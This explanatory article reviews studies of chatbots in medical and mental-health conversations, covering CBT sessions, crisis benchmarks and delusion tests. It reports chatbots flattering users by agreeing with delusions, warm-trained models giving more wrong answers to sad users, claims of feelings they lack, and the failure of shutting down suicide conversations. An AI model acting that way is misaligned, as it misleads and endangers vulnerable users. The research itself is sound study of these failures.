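Another dialogue suggests that more warmth would not have been enough. Amelung and colleagues rated the chatbot's sensitivity positively because it sympathised with the user's stomach ache, asked about food and stress, and suggested working out the cause together. But when the user described bad pain after big meals, lasting up to an hour, the chatbot attributed this to overeating or indigestion and never asked where the pain was. When the user agreed to try its advice, it sent an empty message. The user had to bring up seeing a doctor.

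Twelve conversations can't show how often chatbots fail like this. The longest ones may be long because the chatbot kept failing to answer. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the participants weren't ill. The two experts' first ratings agreed fairly well overall. But they differed on some basic points, such as whether a missing reply was hostile or a technical fault, and settled these by discussion.

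Amelung and colleagues compared chatbots with an ideal and didn't include doctors. Their study doesn't contradict the experiments in which raters preferred chatbots to particular clinicians, because a chatbot can respond better than a hurried doctor and still fall well short of that ideal.

### Therapy sessions with a plan

The chatbots in those dialogues had no plan for running a consultation, but developers can give a purpose-built chatbot one. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues tested a chatbot programmed to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that helps people identify and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a second model in the background tracked the time and the conversation, and moved the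 chatbot from building rapport to defining the problem, then to an exercise and a polite close.

Sixty-five university students with mild to moderate distress, such as worry or perfectionism, each had one 30-minute session with the chatbot and exchanged 49 messages on average. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which raters also use for human therapists. The maximum score is 66, and 40 is the usual threshold for competence. The chatbot reached 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its quality varied widely from student to student, even though every session used the same program and plan.

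To compare the chatbot with human therapists, the researchers pooled earlier studies that had scored therapists on the same scale. The therapists averaged 40.3 and the chatbot, after adjustment, 38.1, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. But the chatbot did not differ significantly from the therapists in the six studies with the best methods, and it outscored those in five studies of medium quality. The therapists' overall lead must therefore come mainly from the remaining, weaker studies, so it is not secure.

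Dolan reports that the chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills, such as communicating empathy and validating feelings, but worse on skills specific to CBT. It had difficulty identifying the beliefs behind a student's problem, guiding students to their own insights, and fitting the exercise to the person. A chatbot can follow a plan for when to move on to an exercise, but choosing the right exercise depends on what it has learned about the student.

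The raters knew they were scoring an AI, and they used a scale designed for recordings, which capture tone of voice. The comparison with human therapists was also indirect, because the therapists had treated different people with different problems. The researchers excluded students with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder, for whom tailoring would probably have been harder.

An earlier comparison was less favourable to the chatbot. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists* describes a survey in which 75 mental health professionals and trainees each read two CBT transcripts, one from a human therapist and one from ChatGPT. Of the participants, 29% rated the human therapist highly effective, while fewer than 10% gave ChatGPT that rating. Norton reports that the model was ChatGPT-3.5 and that participants also found it more rigid and impersonal. Because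 they read only one transcript of each kind, the result may reflect that particular therapist or session.

### What poor tailoring looks like

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies 15 types of problem, grouped under five themes, in LLMs instructed to deliver CBT. Between May 2023 and October 2024, the researchers observed seven trained peer counsellors who wrote the instructions, tested them on themselves in 110 sessions and discussed the results in 60 group meetings. The models were GPT-3.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku. Three licensed psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The researchers compared the problems with professional codes of ethics.

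| Theme | Violations |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Applying a method rigidly; dismissing the person's experience |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Lecturing at length; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; wrongly suggesting that people cause their own distress |
| Deceptive empathy | Using phrases such as "I understand"; posing as a companion |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender, cultural and religious bias |
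| Lack of safety and crisis management | Relying on users to spot errors; mishandling crises; not recognising the limits of its competence; cutting off a distressed person |

The first two themes include the failures of questioning and follow-up found in the medical conversations. The chatbots repeatedly classed quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", a standard CBT category. They forgot what clients had disclosed earlier and offered advice nobody had asked for. In one simulated session, a client from the Global South wrote that their mother had found out they had broken family rules, and that seeing her hurt made them sad. The chatbot replied that their worth did not depend on anyone else's actions or words. That may be good advice for someone whose family has belittled them, but it did not address this client's sadness about having hurt their mother.

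Iftikhar and colleagues set out to identify risks and did not count how often each violation occurred. All three psychologists worked in the same country. The client messages in the simulated sessions came from real conversations with human counsellors, so they did not respond to what the chatbot had written. Clients therefore could not object to a poor reply, and the chatbot had no chance to recover from one. The study is good evidence that these failures occur even when trained counsellors write the instructions, but it doesn't show whether a human counsellor reviewed in the same way would have avoided them.

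### Newer models and harder moments

Newer models are better at choosing what to write next. *HEART* (February 2026) compared people and models using 300 text conversations about troubles such as grief and conflict, each stopped where the supporter should reply. For each conversation, three people from a pool of 12 and each of 16 models wrote the next message. Judges then compared the messages in pairs without knowing who had written them. When a model's message was paired with a person's, human judges preferred the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, with the rest tied.

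In the overall ranking, eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came above the best human. GPT-4o came slightly below, and Llama 3.1 70B was last of the 16. The weak results from GPT-4o and Llama 3 in Amelung's dialogues may therefore understate what later models can do. The ranking calls for some caution because staff from Hippocratic AI, which makes the second-placed model, worked on the comparison.

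The researchers also sorted the messages into 15 strategies, such as asking a clarifying question, naming an emotion or suggesting another way to see the problem. The models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while people used a wider mix. The gap between the most and least used strategies was 60 percentage points for people and between 71 and 80 for the four main model families.

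*HEART* treats human supporters' wider mix of strategies as a sign that they adapt better to the situation. This is plausible, but the mix alone doesn't show it, because choosing strategies at random would produce the most even mix. Better evidence comes from 20 conversations in which the person seeking support was angry, sceptical or resisted help, though these are too few to settle the matter. Human supporters more often acknowledged the tension openly or set a limit, whereas models tended to repeat their reassurance. The leading models only matched the average human in these conversations, although they did better than the average human elsewhere.

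Automatic grading could hide this weakness. LLM judges agreed with human judges on 78.7% of comparisons, almost as often as humans agreed with each other. But when the two disagreed, the LLM judges were more likely to favour warm messages unrelated to the conversation. A developer who used such judges to improve a chatbot could end up rewarding stock phrases.

*HEART* tests one message at a time. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to test chatbots over six turns. In one version, the user became steadily more emotional, moving from detachment to blame, then challenging the chatbot and finally withdrawing. In the other, the user had the same personality and problem but no planned escalation. Running both versions of 298 scenarios on five models produced 2,980 conversations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the breakdowns.

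In some of these breakdowns, the chatbot failed to respond to the user's emotions. It might repeat a refusal word for word, miss the user's growing anger, or follow a line of sympathy immediately with a generic lecture. In others, its ethical guidance was at fault, for example when it played down a harmful act or contradicted its earlier advice. The table shows how many conversations contained at least one breakdown of any type.

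| Model | Without escalation | With escalation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 77% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79% | 91% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 91% | 96% |
| Cosmo-3B | 96% | 97% |
| Emotional-llama-8B | 97% | 97% |

The overall rates probably reflect the strictness of the labelling as much as the chatbots' behaviour. Even without escalation, 84% of conversations in the harmless scenarios counted as breakdowns. Three reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 100 automatic labels to be appropriate, but their agreement was low after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.26). The increase under escalation is more trustworthy because the same labelling applied to conversations with and without it. Most scenarios involved wrongdoing such as theft, so the results may not apply to illness or grief.

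Emotional-llama-8B is a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra training in emotional support. Deng and colleagues measured how repetitive each model's replies were within a conversation. One of their measures is:

Distinct-2 = number of different two-token sequences / total number of two-token sequences

A chatbot that never repeated a pair of tokens would score 1. GPT-4o scored 0.85, Llama-3-8B-Instruct 0.70 and Emotional-llama-8B 0.51. Emotional-llama may have scored lower than the original Llama model partly because its replies were about 60% longer, and longer replies tend to repeat more pairs. The benefit of the extra training is doubtful. Emotional-llama scored 6.8 out of 10 for empathy when GPT-4o graded the replies, compared with 6.5 for the original model, but both scored 6.1 when Gemini 2.5 graded them. Emotional-llama scored lower than the original for ethical guidance with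 both graders.

### Claims to understand and care

In another session from the ethics study, a client whose mother had died wrote about staying busy at work to avoid their feelings. The chatbot called the client a dear friend and wrote that it could "wholeheartedly empathize". One of the psychologists called this kind of wording deceptive empathy. Iftikhar and colleagues adopted the term and applied it even to "I hear you" and "I understand". They argue that these phrases are false, however kind they sound, because they refer to a self that has experiences, and a language model has no such self. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), an earlier paper by the same team, made the same point about "I'm sorry that happened".

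The worry was already familiar in computer science. *The Illusion of Empathy?* (Cuadra, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined displays of emotion in human-computer interaction and was presented at a major conference in the field in May 2024.

Whether such phrases deceive anyone depends on how people read them. People often say "I'm sorry to hear that" as a courtesy, without much feeling, and someone who knows they are using a chatbot may take it the same way. The practitioners feared that users would come to depend on the chatbot and see it as a true companion, but the study did not measure what users believed.

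Some ways of expressing empathy would require a chatbot to make false claims about itself. One psychologist said they might tell a patient who had not slept, "I've had some sleepless nights myself." A chatbot that said this would be inventing an event. Its promise to think about someone on Thursday would also be false. A chatbot can acknowledge feelings without doing this. For example, "it makes sense that you're frightened" implies nothing about the speaker.

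### People who only want information

Many people who consult a chatbot about symptoms may not want sympathy. Amelung and colleagues noticed that participants often typed single words or changed the subject without explanation, as they might with a search engine. They also cite earlier research in which some respondents found a chatbot's pretence of emotion offensive. In *Computer says "No"*, Curry and Cercas Curry (2023) argue that empathetic chatbots which soothe people without any real basis encourage a narrow kind of happiness, defined only as the absence of negative emotions. Some negative emotions are useful. Fear about months of stomach pain, for example, may prompt someone to see a doctor.

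These are good reasons to cut the condolences, and Amelung and colleagues largely agree. They suggest that researchers work on gathering the right information and putting alarming statements in context, instead of training models to produce superficial apologies. But the objection doesn't excuse the other failures. The user with stomach pain asked whether they needed to be seen that day and never got an answer. Even someone who didn't want sympathy would have needed the chatbot to ask how long the pain had lasted and explain why its assessment had changed.

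The participants were acting out illnesses they didn't have, so their brisk manner is also weak evidence about patients. A person's needs can change during a conversation. Someone who pastes in a scan report and asks what a word means may want only a definition at first, but need more than that after learning that the word means cancer.

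## When warmth becomes agreement

Suppose a man who lives alone tells a chatbot that his neighbours are watching him. He says their curtains moved twice when he came home, and he is too frightened to sleep. A stock phrase would not help him, but a chatbot that responds with care to every detail can still make things worse by agreeing that he is being watched.

### Feelings, beliefs and sycophancy

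A good reply might read: "That sounds frightening, and no wonder you can't sleep. I can't tell from here why the curtains moved. Is there someone you trust who could be with you tonight?" This validates him by acknowledging that his fear makes sense, without accepting his explanation for it. Another reply might read: "Trust your instincts. They're clearly keeping track of you." This sounds just as supportive, but it endorses a belief that nothing he has reported justifies.

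The man may be experiencing psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can include hallucinations and delusions (false beliefs that persist despite the evidence). Clinical guidance recommends an approach that *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) calls non-collusive empathy. The clinician acknowledges the person's experience without agreeing with the delusion, and steers them towards coping, safety and professional help. The guidance also advises against blunt contradiction, which can make the person defensive and damage the relationship that treatment depends on.

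Sycophancy is a tendency, so a single reply can't show that a chatbot is sycophantic. If the man had a photograph of a camera pointing at his window, a chatbot could reasonably agree that someone might be watching. A sycophantic chatbot would agree with or without the photograph. Sycophancy doesn't require warmth. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage one-sided attachment, gives the example of a model that agrees with a false mathematical claim.

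Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, turned these distinctions into rules for grading conversations. Under these rules, new evidence should make a model abandon a well-supported position, but insistence or distress alone should not. The model should also accurately acknowledge what the person has shared. A chatbot that called the man "traumatised" when he had said only that he was frightened would break that rule, even if it never agreed with him about the neighbours.

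### How training can reward agreement

The raters whose choices train a reward model can't find out what the man's neighbours are doing, but they can easily tell which of two replies to him feels kinder. A common type of reward model gives each reply a score, r, and predicts the raters' choice like this:

probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, its score will be about 0.4 higher than the other reply's. Because training favours the higher score, a slight preference among raters can give the chatbot a strong tendency to agree.

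In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) suggest that raters may unintentionally reward warmth over correctness. They also suggest that, even without this bias in ratings, a model that learns a warm style from human writing may learn to soften hard truths or avoid contradicting users, as people often do when they want to seem warm. Neither explanation has direct proof, but their experiment tested whether a warmer style brings more errors.

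### Training models to be warmer

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style. They told it to use caring language, validate the user's feelings and keep every fact unchanged. These instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

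The original and warm models answered the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. Each subject had 500 questions except disinformation, which had 125. In some versions, the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed an emotion, stated a false belief, or both.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
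|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warm training added 8.6 points on the medical questions, the largest increase of the four tasks. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any single task. The gap between the warm and original models widened by 60% when users expressed sadness, but did not change significantly with anger or happiness. This is worrying for sensitive care, where many users are sad.

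Warm models made more errors even when the user had stated no belief, so sycophancy accounts for only part of the problem. When the user stated a false belief, sycophancy explains roughly four of the eleven extra points of error. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject it, while a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response" and start to discuss how it could help.

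Four checks make it more likely that warmth was responsible:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one of them. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Their replies were shorter, but after adjustment for length the average increase in errors was still 7.0 points.
- The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Changes in these models' error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13.
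- Asking three of the original models to be warm, without any retraining, also tended to increase errors, but less and not as consistently.

The cold-style comparison is the most convincing because it shows that retraining alone did not cause the damage. But the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, and the researchers compared only 50 of the warm rewrites with the originals. The models answered questions with clear right answers, one at a time, which makes errors easy to count but doesn't show what a warm chatbot would do over a long conversation with someone like the man in the example. Companies also use more elaborate training, which could reduce the trade-off.

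### Testing chatbots with vulnerable users

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a system called SIM-VAIL to test whole conversations. Their simulated users had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania (a state of extreme energy and confidence, with little sleep and impulsive decisions), obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each user also had one of six intents, which the man with the neighbours might express as follows.

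| Intent | Example |
|---|---|
| Belief validation | He asks the chatbot to confirm that the signs add up |
| Risky action | He wants to confront the neighbours and asks whether that makes sense |
| Reassurance and avoidance | He asks to hear that he is safe but won't discuss other explanations |
| Dependence | He calls the chatbot the only one who tells him the truth |
| Minimisation | He describes feeling watched as a harmless quirk |
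| Glorification | He describes it as a gift that lets him see what others miss |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 combinations in three conversations with each of nine chatbots: Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama-3.1-70B. This produced 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges each.

An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions. Two dimensions, overall concerning behaviour and therapeutic quality, were broad. The other 11 covered enabling self-harm, sycophancy, reinforcing harmful beliefs, enabling risky actions, feeding avoidance or reassurance-seeking, encouraging dependence, minimising symptoms, glorifying illness, unsafe medical advice, harm to others, and stigma. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the individual exchanges.

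**Agreement with clinicians.** Twenty-seven doctors in the UK and US rated 375 of the exchanges for concerning behaviour, giving 488 ratings. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two doctors who rated the same exchange agreed less, at 0.41. The judge was therefore about as good a guide as another doctor from this group, but that isn't a high standard. Only ten doctors gave a specialty, and none of them was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who scored a third of the conversations, each as a whole, agreed much better with the judge (0.73 on a measure of absolute agreement), but he was the study's lead author.

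The chatbots showed the most concerning behaviour with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, less with those who had depression or insecure attachment, and the least with those who had OCD. Of the six user intents tested, glorification, dependence and risky action drew the worst replies, and requests for reassurance drew the mildest. The chatbots behaved significantly better with simulated psychologically healthy adults who had the same intents.

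**Differences between chatbots.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average for concerning behaviour, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except in the Grok family. Anthropic's models had both played the users and graded the replies, so the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's average rose to 1.9, still the lowest.

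Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply with psychosis and mania. Some conversations were concerning almost from the start, while others worsened gradually, stayed safe or recovered.

The researchers instructed the simulated users to provoke failures without revealing that aim. The scores therefore show how chatbots perform under pressure, not how often they fail with real patients. Users pushing harder may also explain some of the rise over the conversation. The researchers tested the models through developer interfaces, which lack some of the safeguards and memory features of consumer products. By late 2026, all nine models were at least a year old. Microsoft AI, which makes the chatbot Copilot, paid for the clinician study and employs the senior author. Copilot was not among the chatbots tested.

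### How the loop works

Weilnhammer and colleagues think the worst results come from a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. Replies that would help most people repeatedly strengthen the process that keeps a particular person unwell. In psychosis, that process may be a tendency to find threat or personal meaning in neutral events:

1. A curtain moves, and the man takes it as a sign that the neighbours are watching.
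2. He asks the chatbot whether it could be a coincidence.
3. The chatbot tells him to trust his instincts.
4. He becomes more certain, watches the house more closely and notices more small events.
5. He reports these to the chatbot. Its earlier agreement is now part of the text from which it produces the next reply, so it is more likely to agree again.

In OCD, the process is an intolerance of uncertainty:

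1. A woman has an intrusive thought that she left the stove on.
2. She asks the chatbot whether her flat could burn down.
3. The chatbot tells her, reasonably, that this is very unlikely.
4. Her anxiety drops at once, which teaches her that asking is the way to deal with doubt.
5. The doubt returns and she asks again. She gets no practice in leaving a doubt unanswered, which treatment for OCD would give her.

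Nothing the chatbot told the woman was false, so a check for factual errors or sycophancy could miss the problem. A chatbot can give the same patient answer every time, while a friend might eventually tire of the question or notice the pattern.

In the man's case, the loop depends on how much weight he gives to the chatbot's agreement. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how quickly this can add up:

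new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the belief is true / chance of agreement if it is false)

Suppose he starts 10% sure, which is odds of 1 to 9, and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if he is right. Each agreement doubles the odds. After five, they are 32 to 9, and he is 78% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its agreement is not evidence, and he should still be 10% sure.

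Warning people that chatbots are sycophantic, or preventing chatbots from inventing facts, may not be enough to protect users. *CoMPASS* cites a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which sustained sycophancy can draw even a perfectly rational user into a delusional spiral despite either safeguard.

Some evidence suggests that the influence runs both ways. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes 300 simulated conversations that began with a user whose team had not invited them to lunch. Paranoia in the chatbot's messages predicted more paranoia in the user's next message, and vice versa. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examined real chat logs, in which 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which only the users influenced the chatbots.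 This supports the idea of a loop, but chat logs can't rule out other causes, such as an illness that was already getting worse.

SIM-VAIL tested the loop by changing single messages. In about 500 conversations, the researchers found the first reply that scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale of concerning behaviour. When they made the user's preceding message calmer, the chatbot gave a safer reply. In a separate test, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one. Later replies then scored about 0.4 points lower, and the difference lasted for the five further exchanges they tracked. The effect is small, but it shows that a chatbot's own words influence what it writes later. The experiment can't show whether a real person's belief would also have weakened.

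### Replies to delusional beliefs

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes reports of people developing delusions after using chatbots, with sycophancy as a suspected cause. Researchers can test how chatbots respond to an existing delusion without knowing what caused those cases.

To isolate the effect of the delusion, Aquilina and colleagues created 30 fictional people using features from 40 reported cases, and simulated each one with and without a delusion while keeping the level of distress the same. The delusions concerned a sentient AI, an emotional bond with an AI, or a spiritual mission. An LLM judge graded how far each reply confirmed the delusion, using a measure from an earlier test, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025). The full study, which also tested possible remedies, produced 4,200 conversations.

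With no special instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B in between 53% and 61%. All six models stayed below 6% when the person was distressed but not deluded. So a model that handles ordinary distress well may still be unsafe for someone with a delusion.

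The study also suggests that accepting the delusion does more damage than acknowledging feelings. Longer runs of replies that accepted the person's premises were associated with fewer attempts to direct the person to help in the delusional conversations, but slightly more in the others. Runs of emotional validation were associated with fewer attempts in both kinds of conversation, so a chatbot that only sympathises may also fail to suggest help. None of the delusions involved persecution, so the results may not apply to the man who fears his neighbours.

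*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers selected 589 passages of up to about 20 messages and had newer models write the next reply in each. GPT-5.1 then checked the replies for 16 behaviours identified in an earlier study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). The table gives each model's rate for the group of behaviours most closely tied to delusions, such as endorsing one.

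| Model | Rate |
|---|---|
| Original replies, mostly from GPT-4o | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without extended reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

The researchers chose passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any new set of replies would look better. Even GPT-4o did much better the second time. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4's 15.6% with GPT-4o's new score of 50.3%, and the improvement is still large. But progress wasn't steady, and GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. On sycophancy, GPT-5.4 only returned to about GPT-4 Turbo's level, around 21%.

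Adding 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's delusion-linked rate by about four points, so short test conversations may make a chatbot look safer than it is. However, the models were continuing conversations that another chatbot had already led astray, and a newer model might never have reached that point. The judge agreed moderately with human graders (a kappa of 0.57).

Some replies both correct a delusion and reinforce it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study that compared ChatGPT's app with its developer interface, one reviewer wrote that GPT-5 "both redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence". A grader who checked only for a correction would have passed that reply.

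Chatbots can also raise the possibility of illness too late or, arguably, too early. In November and December 2025, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a stressed and isolated man who gradually became psychotic (*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 raised mental illness on day 3 and told him to stop using the chatbot and seek help. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 raised it on days 5 and 6. GPT-5.1 did so on day 7 or 14, depending on the version, but never advised him to step away from the chatbot. GPT-4o didn't raise it until day 22. DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 never raised it.

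Sterna and colleagues call Claude Haiku 4.5's response premature medicalisation, meaning that it treated the man's experiences as illness too soon. That is debatable, because they also cite evidence that therapy before a first psychotic episode can prevent some people from developing psychosis. To judge the response, we would need to know how often the same model would raise illness with people who are merely stressed or short of sleep. The test can't show this, because its only script ended in psychosis. Each model also had just one conversation, and the man's messages did not change in response to its replies.

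### When validation is the right response

An obvious remedy for sycophancy is to tell the chatbot to put accuracy first. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on eight recent models, using 500 scenarios in which a simulated user applied pressure over five messages. They measured sycophancy in 390 of the scenarios. The other 110 tested whether the model failed to acknowledge the user properly, for example by ignoring or distorting a disclosure. The table shows how often two of the models failed.

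| Instruction | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: poor acknowledgement | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: poor acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Be accurate and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

With the accuracy instruction, all eight models became less sycophantic but worse at acknowledging people. About half of the new failures were severe. On a test that measured only sycophancy, this would have looked like a clear success. Pulipaka and colleagues criticise ELEPHANT, an earlier test, for treating acknowledgement of feelings as a form of sycophancy, which could encourage developers to make chatbots colder.

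An instruction to be both accurate and warm largely avoided this problem in the four models that received it. The result is promising, but it is not independent evidence that the instruction works, because the researchers had adjusted the wording to do well on their own test. The scenarios came from everyday life, and the researchers kept those more likely to make a model fail, so the failure rates are more useful for comparing instructions than for estimating how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

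There are good reasons to keep the warmth. Most frightened people are not deluded, and some who think their neighbours are watching them are right. A chatbot can't investigate, but it can take the fear seriously without deciding whether the belief is true. The fear is real either way, and a person who feels dismissed may stop talking before anyone has suggested help. Validation can also make a correction easier to accept. The man is more likely to consider another explanation for the curtains if the chatbot has first acknowledged why they frightened him.

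A distressed person may hear "that makes sense" as agreement. In a long conversation, repeated sympathy about the neighbours could also keep the person's attention on them, even if the chatbot never confirms the belief. A chatbot can reduce these risks without being cold by naming the feeling precisely, stating what it doesn't know, and moving on to sleep, safety and people who can help. In the study by Aquilina and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at not confirming delusions, but GPT-5.5 was less dismissive of the person's emotions, scoring 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. However, human graders agreed only weakly on what counted as dismissive.

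## Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Suppose a student writes to a chatbot after midnight: "I've found someone to take the cat. They'll all be fine without me." The message doesn't mention suicide, but a clinician would want to know at once whether the student is considering it. A sympathetic reply is not enough here, nor is one that only avoids harmful statements. Families have sued chatbot companies over several suicides, and researchers have built tests for conversations like this one.

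### Six abilities

A good reply draws on six abilities, and a chatbot can have some of them without the others.

| Ability | A good reply to the student | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing risk | Recognises that rehoming the cat may be preparation for suicide | Gives advice on settling a cat into a new home |
| Asking about it | "Are you having thoughts of suicide?" | Never asks, or assumes the answer |
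| Responding with care | Acknowledges how alone the student seems to feel | Sends a stock apology |
| Calming | Suggests one manageable thing to do in the next few minutes | Sends a long list of coping tips |
| Withholding dangerous help | Gives no information that would make self-harm easier | Gives a warning, then the information |
| Connecting to human support | Names a crisis line that works where the student lives, and helps them text a friend | "Please seek professional help" |

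Many safety tests have checked only whether a model refuses a dangerous request. A chatbot that told the student "I can't help with that" would pass such a test.

### When refusing to talk is the failure

A company might prefer its chatbot to end a conversation about suicide quickly. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can do harm. Many people confide in a chatbot because they fear how others would react. If it suddenly withdraws, they may feel rejected and stop looking for help. Research in clinical settings has found that asking about suicide does not plant the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts. That research involved human clinicians, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

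In July 2025, 43 US therapists and trainees tested OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They played five fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a diagnosis of depression, with one in each message. The participants put each disclosure into their own words and recorded what the model's 829 replies contained. Nearly all the replies expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support of some kind. Only 41% named a specific service, and 14% invited the person to keep talking.

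These invitations to talk became rarer as the disclosures added up, even though the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk. When a client disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% if the disclosure came in the first message and 0.8% if it came in the seventh. The study covered only one model and five orderings of the risk factors, so its percentages may not apply to other chatbots.

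Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, a July 2025 comparison of six models, found that Claude and Grok 3 invited further conversation about 83% of the time, while the other four rarely or never did. Sentio also gives the case for stopping, which is that a system that can do little to keep anyone safe might act more responsibly by ending the exchange and firmly urging the person to contact someone they trust or a crisis service.

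The two approaches are compatible for much of a conversation, because a chatbot can give the student a number to ring and keep talking while they decide whether to use it. The right response is less clear when someone talks to the chatbot for hours and never contacts anybody. Sentio concluded that we need more research to know which approach lowers the risk.

### How DistressBench works

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on writing complete replies in crisis conversations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, covering 23 situations that include suicidal thoughts, the aftermath of an attempt, psychosis, eating disorders and grief. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others. Each model wrote its own reply to every message, but the user's next message was the same whatever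 the model had written. The researchers graded only the final reply.

Every conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 items, and there are 6,901 items in total. A clinician gave each item a weight from 1 to 20 according to its importance in that conversation. A reply's score is:

score = total weight of the items it meets / total weight of all the items

An invented rubric for the student's message shows how this works:

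| Item | Dimension | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the student may be thinking about suicide | Identification | 20 | Yes |
| Gives a crisis line and encourages the student to use it | Resources | 18 | No |
| Suggests a way to get through the next few minutes | De-escalation | 8 | Yes |
| Acknowledges the student's loneliness | Compassion | 4 | Yes |

The reply scores (20 + 8 + 4) / 50, or 64%, although it meets three of the four items. If it had missed only the item about loneliness, it would have scored 92%.

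Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro) graded each item, and the majority decided. To check the panel's grades, three clinicians graded replies to 75 of the conversations. Agreement between the panel and individual clinicians averaged a kappa of 0.73, while agreement among the clinicians was 0.64.

### What the 25 models did

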